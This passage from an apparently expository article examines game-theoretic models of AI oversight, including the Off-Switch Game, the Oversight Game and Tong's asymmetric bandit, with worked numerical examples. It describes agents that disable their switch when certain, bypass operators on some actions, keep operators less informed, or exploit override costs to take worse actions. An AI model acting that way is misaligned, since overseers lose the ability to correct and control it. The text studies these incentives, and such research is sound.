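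| 20 | 38% | 27% | −0.1 | −2.1 |

With β = 10, the robot should ask if asking carries no penalty, but cross without asking if the penalty is 2. With β = 20, it should not ask even with no penalty.

If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the margin before any cost is

σ² · E[slope of P(allow)] − |μ| · P(the operator reverses the agent's best guess)

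The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the operator's decisions follow U closely. The second is the loss the agent would expect if the reversals were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because only the car knows what it should do.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes the assumption that errors follow this curve. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the operator first communicates a preference, and the agent uses it to estimate U. When the operator's rationality is limited, the agent keeps its switch only if it is still uncertain about U after this estimate.

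The weakness of this incentive as a safety measure is that it depends on the agent's own belief. An agent that is certain a harmful action is good has no reason to consult an operator who sometimes errs. A designer could make the agent less certain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average return was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced the return, especially when the agent had many possible actions. They also point out that the operator is the agent's only source of information in the game. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide alone.

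### When the operator knows less than the agent

In the Off-Switch Game, the operator knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational operator may not get the final decision.

The main example is an agent that has to delete some files. The operator knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code for the job is in a legacy or a modern format. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

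| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the operator learns nothing about the code from the question. An operator with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects 2 and accepts. The overall expected payoff is 1.

The best plan is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. An operator who is asked can then infer that the code is modern, and refuses if they have version 1.0 or accepts if they have version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The agent bypasses the operator on legacy code even though running it is a mistake on version 2.0 and both of them want the same thing.

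If the agent could tell the operator which code it had, the operator could make every decision and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent loses nothing by always deferring if the operator knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can pass on everything it has observed.

Between these extremes, a better-informed operator may get fewer questions. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the operator can see only the first digit, the agent should always ask, and the expected payoff is 1. If the operator can see the whole version number, the agent should ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the payoff rises to 4/3. The extra detail helps the operator most when the question also identifies the code. Better communication can also reduce the number of questions. In some games, allowing the agent one more possible message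 changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

The shared payoff goes up in these examples, so the drop in deference is not a loss. Garber and colleagues argue that less deference is still a concern if the payoff leaves out some of what the operator cares about. They also consider an operator who ignores what a question reveals. More information can then make the operator's decisions worse, so the agent may have an incentive to keep the operator less informed. All of these results assume that asking does not itself reduce the payoff.

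### An assistant that anticipates overrides

An agent can also plan around an operator who finds it costly to intervene. In the model of Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, an assistant proposes an action a, and a human either lets it happen or overrides it at a cost c. The human overrides when

V(s) − Q(s, a) > c

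This is the threshold rule again, but V and Q are the human's own estimates and may be wrong. The human also assumes that the assistant will make the right choice at every later step.

In the main example, the assistant is driving someone who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but gives in to temptation near a doughnut shop. *Hyperbolic discounting* can represent this by multiplying a reward that is t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, and a vegan meal is worth 10 but takes three steps longer to reach. When the doughnut is ten steps away, its discounted value is 6/11 = 0.55 and the meal's is 10/14 = 0.71, so the person prefers the meal. When the doughnut is one step away, the values are 6/2 = 3 and 10/5 = 2, so the person prefers the doughnut. With ordinary discounting, the three extra steps would always reduce the meal's relative value by the same factor, so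 the preference would not change.

The shortest route to the restaurant passes the doughnut shop, and a detour takes two more steps. In simulations with a strongly tempted human, the result depended on the cost of overriding:

| Cost of an override | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | The human takes the wheel and stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The human accepts the detour and reaches the restaurant |
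| Above 0.4 | The human accepts the shortest route and reaches the restaurant |

The assistant did not know c or k at the start. It tried the shortest route, learned from the overrides and switched to the detour when that was the best route the human would accept. In another test, where the human's model of the task was correct and the assistant's was wrong, the assistant learned to act much as the human would, which improved its performance.

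The cost of overriding gives the assistant some freedom, which it could also misuse. If overriding costs 2, the assistant can choose actions up to 2 worse than the human's choice without being overridden. A human who expects each bad choice to be the last may accept such a loss in aisle after aisle. The doughnut example turns out well because the assistant's judgement is better than the human's.

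Persuading the human can also take a lot of time. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that can test rocks from a distance, but whose operator distrusts its sensor and wants it to drive up to each one. The rover could repeat its measurements until the operator believed them, but this might take longer than visiting all the rocks.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the Off-Switch Game to tasks with many steps. The agent has a fixed policy, σ, that proposes an action at each step. A separate layer chooses whether to *play*, which carries the action out, or to *ask*. At the same time, the operator chooses whether to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it. The two choices determine what happens:

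| | Operator trusts | Operator oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Agent asks | Proposed action | Operator keeps it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The operator cannot override an agent that plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent cases where forcing an intervention is impossible or too costly, and to isolate the agent's reasons for asking.

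The agent and the operator may have different rewards. The main guarantee requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*, which means that one function, Φ, keeps track of both players' incentives. When either player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

V_agent = Φ + K_agent(operator's policy)

V_operator = Φ + K_operator(agent's policy)

Each K is a part of a player's value that only the other player can affect. The guarantee also depends on the *ask-burden assumption* that K_operator does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some state.

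Theorem 1 states that if such a switch does not make the agent worse off, it does not make the operator worse off either. The proof has three steps:

1. The operator's policy stays the same, so K_agent does not change. The change in the agent's value therefore equals the change in Φ.
2. The agent's value does not fall, so Φ does not fall.
3. The operator's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in K_operator. Step 2 shows that the former is not negative, and the ask-burden assumption says the same of the latter.

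Suppose the agent gains 3 by playing instead of asking, and the operator also saves attention worth 1. The operator then gains 3 + 1 = 4. If the operator learned something worth 6 from each question, the operator would instead lose 2 (3 + 1 − 6 = −2), but the ask-burden assumption rules out this case.

The theorem is perhaps more useful in reverse. If playing would make the operator worse off than asking, it would also make the agent worse off, so the agent has a reason to ask.

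### How much the theorem assumes

The ask-burden assumption already contains most of the conclusion. By step 1, the agent's gain equals the change in Φ, so the change in K_operator is the operator's gain minus the agent's gain. The assumption therefore means that the operator gains at least as much as the agent whenever the agent stops asking, so if the agent does not lose by stopping, the operator cannot lose either.

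The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the operator identical rewards. Both K terms are then zero, and the theorem is trivial because anything that raises the agent's value raises the operator's value by the same amount. The hard part is building an agent that has the operator's reward, which the theorem does not help with.

Overman and Bayati also describe a version in which the agent and the operator have different rewards, overseeing always shuts the agent down, and only the operator bears the cost of a question. They assume the proposed action is worth at least as much to the operator as to the agent, which excludes the most worrying case, where the agent values an action more than the operator does. Their proof of the ask-burden assumption for this version also assumes the potential-game condition.

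A weaker guarantee holds when the rewards are nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, then a switch that does not hurt the agent reduces the operator's return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, which equals the robot's reward for four safe crossings. Small differences in reward can therefore allow large losses in long tasks.

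A bigger practical limitation is that the human in the Oversight Game cannot override an agent that plays, even when it should have asked. In practice, most warehouses have a stop button, and a permission system can hold a coding agent's command until someone approves it. The model fits a designer who can train the asking layer on a shared reward, but it offers no protection against an agent that acts to avoid oversight.

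### The cheapest safe policy

For their other results, Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward at each step:

reward = −λ · (1 if an unsafe action takes effect) − c_ask · (1 if the agent asks) − c_over · (1 if the operator oversees)

The designer must specify which actions are unsafe but does not need to know the reward used to train the agent's original policy.

Theorem 2 assumes that at least one pair of policies is safe, meaning that it never leads to an unsafe action from the starting state. In the safe pair with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, neither player can reduce this cost alone without risking an unsafe action. This is because the penalty λ never applies to safe pairs, so their shared return is minus the cost of oversight, and the lowest-cost pair has the highest return among them.

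However, the game also has an unsafe equilibrium, in which the agent always plays and the operator always trusts. If only the agent starts to ask, it incurs c_ask and the operator still lets every action through. If only the operator starts to oversee, the operator incurs c_over and the agent still never asks. Neither can improve the result alone, however large λ is. The learning method Overman and Bayati use is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it could be this one.

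Theorem 3 limits how much oversight can reduce performance on the original task. Suppose every correction a′ satisfies

Q_σ(s, a′) ≥ V_σ(s) − ε

so that replacing one action and then returning to σ costs at most ε. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), because at most ε is lost at each step. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. The bound covers a shutdown only if shutting down is almost as good as letting the agent continue.

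### Tests with simulated operators

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. The agent had learned an efficient route on a map without lava, and they then placed lava at three points along it. When the agent asked and the operator oversaw, the system chose at random among the actions that did not enter lava. The operator could therefore recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

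The two players learned separately. At first, the rates of asking and overseeing were each about 50%, and the violation rate was about 15%. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 training rounds, and the rates of asking and overseeing both settled at 28.2%. The agent learned to ask several steps before the lava, where a sideways move could still put it on a safe route. In another test, the players had unequal costs and settled on different rates, but they still avoided all violations.

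An oversight rate of 28.2% is high for a map with three hazards. Part of the reason may be that random corrections often failed to put the agent on a better route, so it had to ask again. Starting with both rates near 50% probably also helped the players avoid the bad equilibrium, because asking and overseeing often coincided and each player could learn that the combination worked.

The larger test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which assistants use tools such as email and payment services. A language model turned each scenario into a small decision process with about ten states, two of them risky on average. Both the agent and the "human" were language models with 30 billion parameters. They were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30.

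In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to unlock the door for everyone invited to a party. The assistant has to work out who was invited and when their access should end. If it acts without approval, it has an 80% chance of a violation at one step and a 75% chance at the other. Each violation carries a penalty of 40, while asking and overseeing carry a penalty of 3 each.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
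|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
| Ask and oversee at every step | −18 |
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | About 10.5 |

Overman and Bayati give a figure of about 21 for the last strategy, but this seems to exclude the charges for asking and overseeing, which their figure for oversight at every step includes.

Over ten training runs, the average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. The models learned to use oversight mainly at the risky steps:

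| | Risky steps, start | Risky steps, end | Safe steps, start | Safe steps, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | About 85% | 99.4% | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Operator oversees | About 85% | 99.8% | 40–50% | 2.7% |

Much of what the two models learned was therefore when oversight was unnecessary. The risks were also fairly easy to recognise, because the instructions told the agent to ask if a request was ambiguous, and the description of a risky step could mention what information was missing, such as the party's end time. By design, oversight at a risky step always prevented the violation. The experiment shows that two language models can learn to coordinate, but not whether a person would notice the problem when asked.

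### A hazard that only the robot can see

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the four choices and the shared reward but gives each side private information. The agent knows how good its proposed action is, and the operator knows how much each possible outcome matters.

In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket, which the operator cannot see from the floor.

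| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability, sound bracket | Probability, broken bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster, no incident | 500 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Normal pick, unstable shelf later | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |

The grab is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = 430 if the bracket is sound and 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 if it is broken. The operator believes that the bracket is broken with probability 0.30, so the expected value is

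0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49

Stopping the robot is worth 0, so the operator would let it continue. The operator would intervene only if the probability of a broken bracket were above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34.

Suppose the bracket is broken and the robot knows it. Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator treats the question as routine, the operator keeps the estimate of 49 and approves the grab, so asking would raise the loss from 840 to 940. The robot anticipates this and does not ask, and the stack will probably fall. This is an example of the bad equilibrium in the Oversight Game, since both sides want to prevent the accident but neither can do so alone.

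Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question raises the operator's estimate of the risk from 0.30 to 1, and the operator stops the robot. The robot does not know the operator's priorities, though. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to an operator with the values in the table and 0.5 to one who would want the grab in either case. Overseeing is free in this example, so the team's average gain over never asking is

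0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

The robot should ask if the probability that the operator would object is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The operator's initial estimate of 0.30 does not affect this threshold, because the robot already knows about the hazard when it decides. The estimate affects only how often the warning is needed, and therefore the average gain.

The gain shrinks if the robot also asks when nothing is wrong. Suppose it asks in a share x of the cases with a sound bracket, and an operator who would object to a hazard still stops it every time. Each false warning costs 100 and has a 0.5 chance of preventing a grab worth 430. The average gain is then

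96 − 0.70 · x · (0.5 × 430 + 100) = 96 − 220.5x

which is zero when x is about 0.44. If the robot asked every time, the question would tell the operator nothing, and the team would simply lose 100 per grab.

Operators also have to respond to the warning. If operators who would object stop the robot after a share r of the warnings, the gain from asking is 0.30 × (420r − 100), which is positive only if r is above 0.24. At the 13.6% rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the average gain would be about −13 per grab. Those testers saw the dangerous command among many routine requests, so a request for approval gave them little reason to suspect a hazard. A designer could make warnings easier to recognise by reserving a separate signal for them.

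### Learning to trust the warning

If the same hazard persists for many rounds, the operator can learn about it from accidents. A dropped item or a toppled stack proves that the bracket is broken. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick followed by an unstable shelf, is twice as likely if the bracket is broken, so it raises the operator's estimate from 0.30 to 0.46. A single grab is therefore enough to push the estimate past the threshold of 0.34, but its expected cost is 840.

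Other hazards may take longer to reveal themselves. Tong proves that, if every outcome is possible both with and without the hazard, the expected number of rounds before the operator is willing to intervene is at least

L / η

L is the distance between the operator's initial belief and the threshold, measured in log-odds, and η is the average evidence from one round. Slow, ambiguous damage makes η small, so the robot may repeat a harmful action many times before the operator objects.

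The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects the operator to approve the action. In Tong's version, the operator interprets the question only after the current round and stops the robot starting with the next one. The warning then causes an immediate loss of 100 but prevents harm only later, so the threshold for asking rises from 0.12 to 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 if γ is 0.9. This calculation compares a robot that warns with one that repeats the grab forever without intervention, which is a weak comparison for the broken bracket because one grab would teach the operator enough to intervene. Tong leaves open how best to combine warnings with learning from outcomes.

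The robot and the operator still share one reward in all of these calculations, so the robot has no reason to hide or invent a hazard. If their rewards differed, the operator would also have to consider why the robot was asking, and the robot's silence would be weaker evidence that the shelf was safe.
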